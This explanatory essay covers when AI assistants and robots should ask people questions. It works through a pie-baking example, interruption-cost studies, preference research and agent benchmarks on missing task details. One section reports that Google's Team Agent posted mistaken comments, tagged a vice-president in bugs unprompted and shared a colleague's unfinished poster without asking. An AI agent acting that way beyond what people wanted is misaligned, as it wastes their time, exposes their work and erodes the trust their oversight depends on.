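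| What the robot asked for | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked easiest by | Ranked smartest by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict on one movement | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 people | 3 people |
| A general rule | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 people | 13 people |
| A demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 people | 2 people |

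More people found the concrete verdict easiest, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Each kind of question was also always paired with the same task. Five people had trouble understanding a question about a rule and needed to hear it again. Excluding these five, the average time to answer that question falls to 4.1 seconds. Asking for a verdict and asking about a rule each took about 17 seconds, including the time the robot needs to act out the movement.

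Cakmak and Thomaz didn't measure whether the answers were right, but the participants' comments suggest how each kind of question can go wrong. One person couldn't say yes or no to pouring at different heights because it depended. Another approved the way the robot poured cereal, then noted on the questionnaire that it would work only with a full box. A robot that treated this "yes" as a rule would spill cereal or pour none once the box was half empty.

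A less reliable answer can still be worth more if it covers more cases. Suppose the robot will make ten desserts for Alice, each with one open detail and the same odds and rewards as the pie, and each question carries a penalty of 1. If the robot asks once whether she likes desserts sweet or tart, it will get each detail right 70% of the time. That question is worth 10 × 1 = 10, for a net gain of 9. Asking a concrete question about each dessert, with 90% reliability, is worth 10 × 3 = 30, for a net gain of 20. With a penalty of 3 per question, the general question would gain 7 and the concrete ones nothing. The general question is better once the penalty exceeds about 2.2.

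### Telling the person what the robot doesn't know

A person may give a poor answer because they don't know what the robot is trying to find out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes an earlier method for the coffee-carrying robot. If the cup's distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or was too busy keeping the cup upright. So it says it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations.

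Twelve people tried this and two other versions with a real robot arm, answering with demonstrations instead of words. The table shows how much the robot's reward changed after it learned from the demonstrations, scaled by the range of rewards among the possible movements.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload score | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
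| Performed the movement it had learned so far | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

People who watched the robot perform the movement often misidentified what it had failed to learn. Naming the feature worked better, although it is the more abstract explanation. Workload and preference did not differ significantly between the two explanations. Some participants liked having a particular movement to fix, while others liked being told where to direct their effort.

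The gain depended on how the robot weighted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot could assume that people were attending to it, so it gave their demonstrations more weight on that feature and less on the others. Without this weighting, the reward fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two versions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three versions, the differences were no longer significant. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which question the person was trying to answer. Similarly, Alice's "not too sharp" should be more useful to a robot that knows she was talking about the fruit and not the knife.

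The dish-stacking robot in *Here's What I've Learned* chooses each question by adding two scores, one for information gain and one for how well the question would show what the robot has learned. Since it is unsure only about the height, it shows two movements that differ in height but both end in a neat stack. A robot that considered only information gain might show a movement that doesn't end in a neat stack, and the person would think it had learned nothing about stacking.

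Ten people taught a robot arm three tasks with each kind of question, answering eight questions each time. They rated the revealing questions as easier to answer and clearer about what the robot still had to learn, and the robot learned about as well with either kind. Ten others could stop answering whenever they thought the robot was ready to stack dishes by itself. It was usually ready after two to four questions, but people stopped after about six revealing questions and answered all twelve of the other kind. At a penalty of 1 per question, the revealing questions would have reduced each person's total penalty by about 6.

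Even so, some participants didn't know how to answer when one movement was better in height and the other in stacking. The pie task would have the same problem if the robot showed Alice an apple pie with a lattice top and a plain cherry pie, because her choice might be about the crust.

### Preferences that form while a person answers

The noisy-choice model assumes that a person has a settled reward and sometimes fails to report it. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review of psychology research, Slovic argues that people often work out what they prefer only when asked, and that how they are asked affects the result.

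Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated this in a Las Vegas casino. They offered gamblers two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Gamblers chose each bet about equally often, but when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, they priced the riskier bet higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the riskier one higher.

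Slovic explains that people who set a price tend to start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little for the odds, whereas people who choose pay more attention to the odds. Both questions were concrete and concerned the same two bets, but an assistant that learned from prices would often reach the opposite conclusion from one that learned from choices. It isn't clear what a "right" answer would be here, so r in the formula for the pie has no clear meaning either.

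The same effect appears in trade-offs between values. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Others were given the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% of them would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

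An assistant could reduce this problem by asking people to make the same kind of decision it has to make. If the robot will have to pick one filling, it can ask Alice to pick one instead of rating each out of ten. But Slovic warns against assuming that a choice reveals the true preference and that only the price is biased. *Beyond expert users* (2026) instead describes an assistant that helps people form a preference. In its study, people answered questions about ten features of a sweater, such as the neckline, and could say they weren't sure and ask to see examples.

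How much this matters depends on the choice. Slovic applies the theory to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs or surgery. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets, where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Alice has eaten a lot of pie, so she probably knows which kind she likes, but she may have no settled view on how a new robot should organize her kitchen.

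### A concrete question doesn't have to come late

A situated question is about a concrete choice and comes when that choice is at hand. If people answer such questions well, the reason could be the concreteness, the timing or both. The robot can vary the two separately:

| | Before Alice leaves for work | When the crust is ready |
|---|---|---|
| General question | "Do you like desserts sweet or tart?" | "Do you like desserts sweet or tart?" |
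| Concrete question | "Should tonight's pie have these apples or these cherries?" | "Should tonight's pie have these apples or these cherries?" |

The robot experiments described above mostly varied what the robot asked or showed, and people answered while they were still teaching it. The results therefore support asking clear, well-chosen questions, which two-phase reward learning can also do. A robot can show Alice photographs at breakfast or simulate a movement before it carries a real cup. Only questions about details that nobody knows yet, such as what is in the pantry, have to wait.

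There is less evidence on when to ask. *EgoAsk* (2026) collected people's views on a household robot that asked them where objects belong, either while they were tidying up or afterwards. One participant enjoyed chatting while working, but another found the many detailed questions disruptive. A third preferred to answer afterwards in a comfortable place, even though remembering took some effort. Another suggested that the robot ask on the spot only about objects whose place varies, and ask later about those that always go in the same place.

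*ProCompNav* (2026) compares two schedules for a robot searching for an object. The robot either explores for a long time and then asks several questions in a row, or asks them at regular intervals. The experimenters wanted to know which schedule felt more comfortable, and told participants that wrong answers were acceptable.

None of these studies compared how accurately people answered the same question before a task and in the middle of it, so it is still unclear whether Alice would answer "apples or cherries?" more reliably in the evening than at breakfast. To find out, researchers would have to keep the wording and pictures the same, randomly assign people to one time or the other, and compare their answers with what they ended up happiest with.

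### The case for asking in a calm moment

An answer given during a task could also be worse. Slovic lists time pressure and framing among the things that sway people's decisions. If Alice comes home hungry, she may choose whichever pie will be ready sooner and regret it when she eats.

The robot's own work can also influence her answer. Suppose it has already peeled the apples, and when she wants cherry she says "apple is fine" 30% of the time to avoid wasting them. Her answer is then worth 2.8 instead of 4. She may really prefer apple once the alternative means throwing food away, but the robot shouldn't conclude that apple is her favourite. A leading question could have a similar effect. Cakmak and Thomaz noticed that people added "right?" to a question when they strongly expected a yes, and a robot that asked "Apple, right?" might get a yes even when she wants cherry.

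Some preferences also cover a longer period than any one choice, such as the weekly calorie budget of Hadfield-Menell's coffee drinker. A robot that asked "rich or light?" every morning would mostly learn about that morning's craving. If it asked at the weekend how the owner wanted to drink coffee over the coming week, it would be more likely to hear about the budget.

Slovic's theory gives a further reason to allow time for reflection. If people build their preferences as they answer, a careful process can help them build better ones. Slovic and two colleagues proposed this for environmental surveys, which often ask people to put a price on something like a wetland. They recommended that survey designers break the decision into its separate values and help people combine them. The philosopher Douglas MacLean pointed out the danger of this for doctors, who help form a patient's preference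 when they explain the options and have to do so without dominating the patient. An assistant that leads Alice through a long discussion of her values would have the same influence over her.

The robot could ask a general question in advance and a concrete one later, but for a single pie this isn't worthwhile. If the general answer is 70% reliable and the concrete one 90%, the robot would still follow the concrete answer whenever the two disagreed, so it would earn 9 − 2 = 7, compared with 8 for the concrete question alone. The general question is useful if its answer applies to many meals, or if it reveals something that a choice between apples and cherries wouldn't, such as a guest who can't eat nuts.

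## What does a question cost the person who is asked?

In the examples so far, a question subtracts 1 from Alice's reward at home and 3 at work. Those numbers are assumptions. To get real ones, a designer has to look at everything that happens from when a question arrives until the person is fully back in her own work.

| Part of the cost | What it mostly depends on |
|---|---|
| Noticing | How the question arrives: a ringing phone, a pop-up, a line in a list |
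| Reading or listening | The length of the question |
| Thinking | How hard the choice is |
| Answering | Whether a nod is enough or the person has to type an explanation |
| Returning to one's own work | What the person was doing, and how far into it they were |
| Annoyance | The timing, and how many questions came before |
| Lost trust | Whether the question seemed worth asking |

The simplest way to include all this in the calculation is a fixed penalty for each question, like Alice's 1. This works well enough if the questions are all short and her situation hardly changes.

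A penalty based on length accounts for reading and answering, and REVOIR uses one when it counts words. Suppose again that Alice's penalty of 1 at home consists of 0.8 for the interruption and 0.2 for the exchange itself. If the exchange takes ten words, each word adds 0.02 to the penalty. A 50-word explanation from the robot would then add 1, doubling the penalty to 2. The explanation is worth adding only if it makes her answer at least ten percentage points more reliable.

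The fee can also depend on what the person is doing. The exchange takes no longer at the office, so it still accounts for 0.2 of the fee there, and the interruption accounts for the other 2.8. Shortening the question can therefore reduce the fee by at most 0.2, while waiting until Alice is home reduces it by 2. Some designs make answering easier. Google Research's *Sensible Agent*, an assistant for augmented reality, might let someone whose hands are busy cooking confirm with a nod.

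### Interrupting at a better moment

Even a very short interruption can slow people down after it ends. Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones of Cardiff University interrupted people during a seven-step computer task. After an interruption of only five seconds, people took longer than normal on the next step because they had to work out where they had got to, according to Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009).

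Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether some moments are better than others to interrupt someone. They first showed 25 people videos of three office tasks and asked them to mark where each part ended and the next began. They predicted that the best moments would be the boundaries most people agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that people divided differently.

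Sixteen students then did each of three tasks four times: correcting a document, summarizing a news clip and searching the web for a professor's publications. In one round nothing interrupted them. In the other three, a full-screen pop-up showed the start of a news story, and they had to choose a title for it. The pop-up appeared at the predicted best or worst moment, or at a random one. In the editing task, for example, the best moment was just after a correction and the worst was partway through one. The table shows how much higher the students' ratings were at the other moments than at the best one.

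| Rating | Worst moment | Random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | +56% | +43% |
| Frustration | +49% | +20% |
| Time pressure | +55% | +37% |

The students also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their work when it interrupted at the best moment than at the worst. But timing did not measurably change how long the tasks took. The study had only 16 people, and annoyance and frustration differed reliably between the best and worst moments but not between the best and random ones. Some of the effect may come from the news clip, because a badly timed pop-up covered the video while it was playing.

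If Alice's whole penalty rose in step with annoyance, a question that subtracts 1 between two chores would subtract 1.56 in the middle of one. Each step of delay subtracts 1, so an idle robot should hold its question for the end of the chore only if that comes within about half a step. A robot with other work to do can wait longer. (Ratings of annoyance can't really be converted into rewards this directly, so the half step is only an illustration.)

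Programmers seem to have a similar reaction to an AI assistant in their code editor. In a five-day field study, they engaged with 52% of the suggestions that arrived just after they saved a finished change, and dismissed 62% of those that interrupted them mid-task. These figures come second-hand from a machine-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Google's AI Teammate Study Warns Against What Ando Just Launched* (2026).

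### Faster work, more stress

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German students, to play a human-resources manager who has come back from holiday to a full inbox. They answered three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question they had to answer at once. The questions were about human resources in one set and about something else in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for 240 employees.

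| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The first row leaves out the time people spent on the questions. When the supervisor kept interrupting, people worked through the emails faster, made no more errors and were just as polite, but their stress rose by about a third. Mark and colleagues think people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose.

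A designer who measured only the time Alice spends on her own work would conclude from these figures that questions help her. Measuring only time would also be misleading in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment, where a badly timed pop-up didn't measurably slow anyone down. A realistic penalty for a question has to include how the person feels, which designers usually have to find out by asking them.

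Questions on the same topic raised stress as much as unrelated ones, so a coding agent can't assume that its question is harmless because the user is already thinking about the project. But the supervisor's questions didn't help anyone answer the emails, while an assistant's question may improve the user's work.

Each set of emails took only about 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would get used to the interruptions or wear out over a working day. People who were more open to new experiences finished interrupted work faster. Unexpectedly, people with a greater need for structure did too. Together, the two traits explained only 14% of the variation in speed.

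### When the person may not want anything

An assistant that isn't sure whether the person wants help at all can also do nothing, rather than ask or act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that scanned a user's email and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this, then stayed silent, asked, or went ahead.

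Suppose the robot knows Alice's favourite filling but not whether she wants a pie tonight. A pie is worth 10 to her if she wants one and −5 if she doesn't, because of the wasted food. Doing nothing is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants a pie, the robot's options at home are worth:

- bake without asking: 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5
- ask, then bake only if she says yes: 10p − 1
- do nothing: 0

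The robot should do nothing if p is below 0.1, ask if p is between 0.1 and 0.8, and bake without asking if p is above 0.8.

If Alice is at work, asking is worth only 10p − 3, where p is the probability that she wants a pie. The robot should then do nothing if p is below 0.3, ask if it is between 0.3 and 0.4, and bake if it is above 0.4. A more burdensome question shrinks the middle range from both ends, so the robot should do nothing in some cases where it would otherwise have asked, and bake in others where p is higher. If the penalty for asking rises above about 3.3, the robot should never ask.

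Horvitz adds that an unwanted action can interrupt someone too. A calendar that opens over the document someone is writing does more harm the more absorbed they are, so the threshold for acting should rise as well. This doesn't apply when the action interrupts no one, as when a robot bakes quietly in an empty kitchen.

LookOut also timed its offers. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with longer messages before they accepted help, so the program waited longer before offering help with those. It could learn how long to wait for a particular user from how soon they opened the calendar themselves. If it asked a question and nobody answered, it waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. When it couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar for the whole week instead of asking, which gave the user a useful start.

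More recent systems make similar choices. *PRISM* (2026) also uses a threshold to decide, but it estimates two probabilities: that the person needs help and that they will accept it. *When2Talk* (2026) compares two in-car agents: one that speaks whenever something happens on a ride, and one that can speak immediately, speak later or stay silent.

### Predicting how busy someone is

All these thresholds depend on how much a question would disturb the person right now. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), measured this in dollars. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a given interruption, such as a phone call, in each of several states. The expected cost of interruption is then

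ECI = Σ_j P(state j | evidence) × (cost in state j).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Alice is concentrating. A question subtracts 3 if she is and 1 if she isn't, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

The system used evidence from the person's computer, calendar, microphone and camera, including which program they were using, how often they switched programs, whether anyone was talking and whether they were looking at the screen. To train it, two office workers watched five hours of video of their own work and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost. The system then chose the right label 73% of the time for one worker and 64% for the other. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 53% and 37% of the time.

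These figures probably overstate how well the system works. Horvitz and Apacible divided the recordings into two-second pieces and tested the system on pieces chosen at random, so most test pieces came from within seconds of a piece the system had already learned from. The first worker's label changed only about once every minute and a half, so two pieces that close together usually had the same label.

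When Horvitz and Apacible applied each worker's model to the other worker, accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than always choosing the most common label. A model trained on data from both workers and a third person reached 55% and 66%. An assistant with a new user could start with a shared model like this and adjust it over time.

The system also predicted how long it would be until a person was easy to interrupt. An assistant needs this forecast to apply the deferral rule. The system chose the correct time range out of five 61% of the time for the first worker and 69% for the second, but for the second worker, always choosing the most common range would have been right 65% of the time.

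### Robots that ask for help

An office robot may have to ask for help from people who have no part in its task. Carnegie Mellon's CoBot robots have no arms, so they need someone to press the lift button for them. In *Is Someone in this Office Available to Help Me?* (2012), Stephanie Rosenthal, Manuela Veloso and Anind Dey found that several people in the building were willing to help, but their own work limited when they could. The person closest to the robot didn't always have time, so the researchers had the robot plan routes that made it more likely to find an available helper, and a longer trip can be worthwhile if it spares a busy person.

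People who have agreed to teach a robot are more welcoming of questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (2010), Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz had 24 people teach concepts to a humanoid robot. Depending on the version, the robot asked a question on every turn, only under certain conditions, only when the teacher invited one, or never. People preferred all three questioning versions to the silent one, and the robot also learned better with them. Each had its own drawbacks, so the experiment doesn't show that one number of questions is best. The teachers also had no other work to return to, so they were spared one of the largest parts of the burden of being asked.

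### What unwanted messages do over months

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two per person. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied Team Agent, an AI agent that worked with more than 20 teams at Google over five months. It joined their chats and documents, and could file bugs, schedule meetings and message people without being asked. The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams.

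The agent once left so many mistaken comments on documents that, in one participant's words, it "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When colleagues were happily debating something in a chat, it offered to set up a meeting. One participant pointed out that such an offer creates a social obligation, because someone has to turn it down.

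A message in a group chat burdens everyone who reads it, as *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) also notes. Team Agent was active in one channel with 1,500 people. If a message there subtracts only 0.01 for each reader, it subtracts 15 in total, more than Alice's pie is worth.

The loss of trust lasted longer. One participant began ignoring Team Agent early on, after learning "not to trust it". Another felt they had to watch everything it did. Participants compared it to a new employee, who starts with easy tasks and gets more freedom after doing them well. Team Agent had its full powers from the first day, and one participant said they might have accepted those powers if the agent had earned them.

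A penalty on the current question doesn't include this effect, which comes later. Suppose each pointless question makes Alice 2 percentage points less likely to answer later ones. When she doesn't answer, the robot guesses the filling, which earns 3 less than asking her at home. Over the next 50 pies, the expected loss from one such question is 50 × 0.02 × 3 = 3, three times the original penalty. If she forgets the question after ten pies, the loss is 0.6.

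The interviews can't show how common these reactions were, because Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. One person called it a "lifesaver", and another was grateful when it found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month. Most of the messages people complained about were comments, nudges and offers, not questions about what someone wanted, so a well-chosen question might have annoyed them less.

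### When people mind not being asked

Some complaints were about questions the agent hadn't asked. When one participant told a colleague that a poster was going well, Team Agent immediately posted a link to the unfinished poster, which was in a shared folder. A quick private question would have prevented this. Another participant felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us", and this affected how they judged everything it did. People who felt they had a say in how their team used the agent were more patient with its mistakes.

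Several people also wanted to make certain decisions themselves, regardless of who would decide better. One said that employees are "paid to make those decisions". Some of Scerri and colleagues' users also wanted to keep certain decisions for themselves.

A designer can include this by adding a penalty, e, for deciding without the person, even when the decision is right. If Alice is home, asking earns 9, and adding the likelier filling without asking earns 10p − e, where p is the probability that the filling is the right one. The robot should ask if p is below 0.9 + e/10. If e is 0.5, it needs to be 95% sure before it skips the question. If e is 1 or more, it should always ask, even when it already knows the answer.

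The value of information in that last case is zero, so the question is purely a courtesy. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that act without a request, allows for this by stating that a question's total value can include its immediate effect on the interaction as well as the value of what the assistant learns.

An assistant can also keep someone involved by telling them what it is doing. A note like the earlier "making apple" may be enough if Alice mainly wants to stay informed, but it wouldn't be enough if she wants to choose. Silence can also leave people with more work. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) point out that turning off notifications may reduce disruption but increase the effort it takes to stay informed.

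### Learning one person's tolerance

Alice could tell the robot when and what to ask. LookOut let its users set two thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. But people may not know in advance how a question will feel in the middle of their work, and a threshold they set once doesn't adjust as their circumstances change during the day.

In *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible had the computer ask people from time to time whether they were busy. A small pop-up offered two buttons, "busy" and "not busy", and the system learned to predict the answer from what the person was doing. After four colleagues had used it for several weeks, its accuracy ranged from 70% to 87%. The strongest predictors differed from person to person. For one manager, they included the number of windows visited in the last five minutes and whether the manager was in a conversation.

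The four people found the pop-ups somewhat annoying, so learning how much a question disturbs someone also disturbs them. Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, applied the value of information to this problem and compared four versions of BusyBody in a two-week study with 44 colleagues. One version asked at random times, four times an hour unless the user changed the rate. Another asked whenever it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that the person was busy. The other two asked only if the expected improvement in later predictions was worth more than the cost of interrupting, which Kapoor and Horvitz set at $2 if the person was busy and $1 if not. One of these two could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted the person's situation.

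A personal model still needs a way to measure whether an interruption was worth it. Tao An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, *When Should the Agent Speak?*, finds that two groups of researchers have worked on this while rarely citing each other. From 1999 to 2017, the first group carefully modelled the cost of interruption but had no capable assistants that could use the models. The second group has had capable assistants since 2024 but accounts for only part of that cost, for example by penalising false alarms.

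Health apps can get around this problem by prompting people at randomly chosen moments and checking a validated short-term outcome, which shows when prompts help. An argues that general assistants have no comparable outcome, so developers have no agreed reward for training them. *Proactive Service Agents* reaches a similar conclusion and notes that most of the evidence comes from constructed examples, replayed recordings and short simulations.

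Without a better measure, a developer might count complaints and treat silence as a sign that all is well. This can go badly wrong. Suppose Alice ignores 60% of the robot's texts when she is busy and 10% when she is free, and the robot thinks there is a 30% chance that she is busy. If she doesn't reply, Bayes' rule raises that chance to

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.

The expected penalty for asking again rises from 1.6 to 2.44. A robot that took her silence as permission to keep texting would bother her most when she was busiest. BusyBody avoided this mistake by recording people as busy if they were using the computer or talking and didn't answer a prompt within a minute.

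Complaints can also stop because people have given up. The participant who ignored Team Agent had little reason to keep objecting to its messages. Others moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent, and one suspected that the whole team was using its shared chat less. A system that measured annoyance by complaints would have counted all this as improvement. The robot would make the opposite error if it stopped asking because Alice once ignored it. It would never find out that she would welcome a question on a quieter evening, so it should try again occasionally.

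A signed agreement may not settle what people have consented to. Before Team Agent joined a team, everyone on the team signed an agreement, and it could send private messages only to people on an approved list. One participant still couldn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages. An assistant should keep a record of what a person has explicitly allowed, show it to them from time to time, and make it easy to change. If Alice says "just surprise me", the robot has permission to choose the filling, but three unanswered texts are evidence that she is busy, not that she wants apple.

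## How late in a long task does an answer still help?

The deferral rule depends on d, the expected loss from working without the answer for a while. For the pie, d is 0 while the robot makes the crust and large once it adds the filling. On most real tasks nobody knows d in advance, but researchers can estimate it by giving an agent the missing information at different points and comparing how often it succeeds.

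Gulati and colleagues did this with 84 tasks whose instructions lacked one or two details. The tasks came from a larger set of 285 that Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had made by deleting details from complete instructions. The missing details were of four kinds:

- goals, such as the format of the result
- inputs, such as the folder that holds the data
- constraints, such as a date range or a threshold
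- context, meaning background knowledge about the job

The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. Each agent attempted each task three times in each condition, for a total of 6,048 runs. The agents had full instructions, lacked the detail throughout, or received it at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the run. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and, on MCP-Atlas only, DeepSeek V3.2, all from late 2025.

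The agents couldn't ask for the detail in these runs. It arrived in a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The percentages are of the average length of a run with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas that was 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after one or two actions.

### How work commits an agent to a guess

Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as more of the work came to depend on the missing detail. Let C(t) be the share of the actions up to time t that depend on it. Their model sets an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

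VoI(t) ≤ VoI(0) × (1 − C(t)).

They predicted that C would rise quickly for goals and context, which shape almost everything an agent does, and more steadily for inputs, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right source by itself. An agent may not notice a constraint until it has broken it, and repairing the damage can then take more effort than the information saves.

In the pie task, Alice's answer is worth 4 at the start. Making the crust doesn't depend on the filling, so C stays at 0 and the answer is still worth 4. Once the robot has added apple, one of its two actions depends on the filling, and the limit on the answer's value falls to 2. If the robot can't replace the pie, the answer is now worth nothing. But if it can make another pie for a total loss of 1, the answer is worth 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, which is above the limit. The formula therefore holds only when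 the agent can't undo its work, as Gulati and colleagues assume. It also counts every action equally, although adding the filling matters far more than most steps.

### Results on short tasks

The results were clearest on MCP-Atlas. The table shows the share of cases (one task with one model) in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
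|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| At 10% of the run | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Knowing the goal from the start raised the agent's success rate by 0.40. An agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through the task kept nearly all of that gain. It kept a quarter of the gain if it learned the goal at 30%, a tenth at 50%, and none after that.

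Gulati and colleagues conclude that inputs can wait longer, until about the midpoint, but the data support this only weakly. Knowing the input from the start produced a gain of 0.24, and almost half of that was gone when the agent learned it 10% of the way through the task. At 30% and 50%, the gain was 0.03, or about one case out of 28. The goal results come from even fewer cases, 18, but the drop from 14 successes at 10% to 9 at 30% is harder to attribute to chance.

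This benchmark provides little evidence about the other two kinds of detail, constraints and context. Agents succeeded 12% of the time on the constraint tasks whether or not they knew the constraint, so there was no benefit for a delay to reduce. Only five cases tested context.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

According to the study's abstract, getting any kind of answer after the midpoint of a task leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but this did not happen on SWE-Bench Pro.

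| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing constraint | Missing input |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the instructions | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| At 10% of the run | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

When a constraint arrived 90% of the way through a task, the success rate was still 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it. Late goals and inputs helped too. Across all three benchmarks and all kinds of detail, 22 results cover answers that arrived at 70% or 90%. Twelve are above the success rate for never getting the answer, four equal it and six are below it, some only slightly, such as 0.39 against 0.40.

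The SWE-Bench Pro figures probably make late answers look somewhat better than they are. Some repairs took only one action when the agent had full instructions, so all five points fell on that action and the "90%" answer came at the beginning. The groups were also small (12 to 31 cases each). In several, agents that got the detail as a separate message did better than agents that had it in their instructions, which Gulati and colleagues attribute to chance and to the message being easier to notice.

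I would treat the steep early loss on MCP-Atlas goals as a real finding and the claim about harm after the midpoint as unproven.

### Why agents recover badly

Gulati and colleagues also counted the actions that an agent took before the detail arrived but didn't take in a fully informed run. By this measure, none of the early work on TheAgentCompany was wasted when the detail came 10% of the way through the task, and 21.7% was wasted when it came 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. These figures are upper limits on wasted work, because an agent that looks through the wrong tables may still learn something useful.

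In one MCP-Atlas task, the user wanted data in a format suited to a spreadsheet. The agents chose JSON, a format for programs, when they had to guess. When they were told "CSV" 10% of the way through the task, they produced it from the start. At 50%, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Exporting a file again is usually easy, so the late answer could still have helped if the agents had gone back.

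Coding agents also struggle to correct their work after feedback. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents correctly added newly requested behaviour at the first attempt 77.3% of the time. But when a stage of the work failed its checks and the agents received feedback, they got everything right within two revisions only 15.4% of the time, often fixing one requirement but leaving another unmet. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that web agents also have trouble when a user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement partway through a task.

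*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) attributes this to the work the agent has already done. The correction is in the conversation, but the plan, the choice of files and the half-written code still follow the old assumption. The paper advises restarting from the current specification instead of patching. If the work can be redone, restarting makes a late answer as useful as an early one, apart from some delay. Restarting can't restore a deleted database or recall a sent email.

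### When agents choose for themselves

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions whenever they liked, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not given |

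Gemini did not ask questions even though the prompt told the models that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asked at the best time. But the evidence that asking early is best comes mostly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, success on tasks with a missing goal stayed between 0.08 and 0.12 no matter when the answer arrived, and was 0.12 with no answer. Those tasks were so hard that asking earlier might not have helped.

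Pu, Lee and colleagues measured whether agents asked questions and how much asking helped. They made their tasks by having a language model pick out details that seemed important and hard to guess, then delete one or two. Agents attempted each altered task several times. A missing detail counted as critical if they always failed and harmless if they always succeeded. The set includes some tasks with harmless deletions to detect needless questions. A simulated user answered questions about the deleted details and told the agent to use its judgment on anything else.

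The table shows the share of attempts in which an agent asked something, and then how much being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1 |

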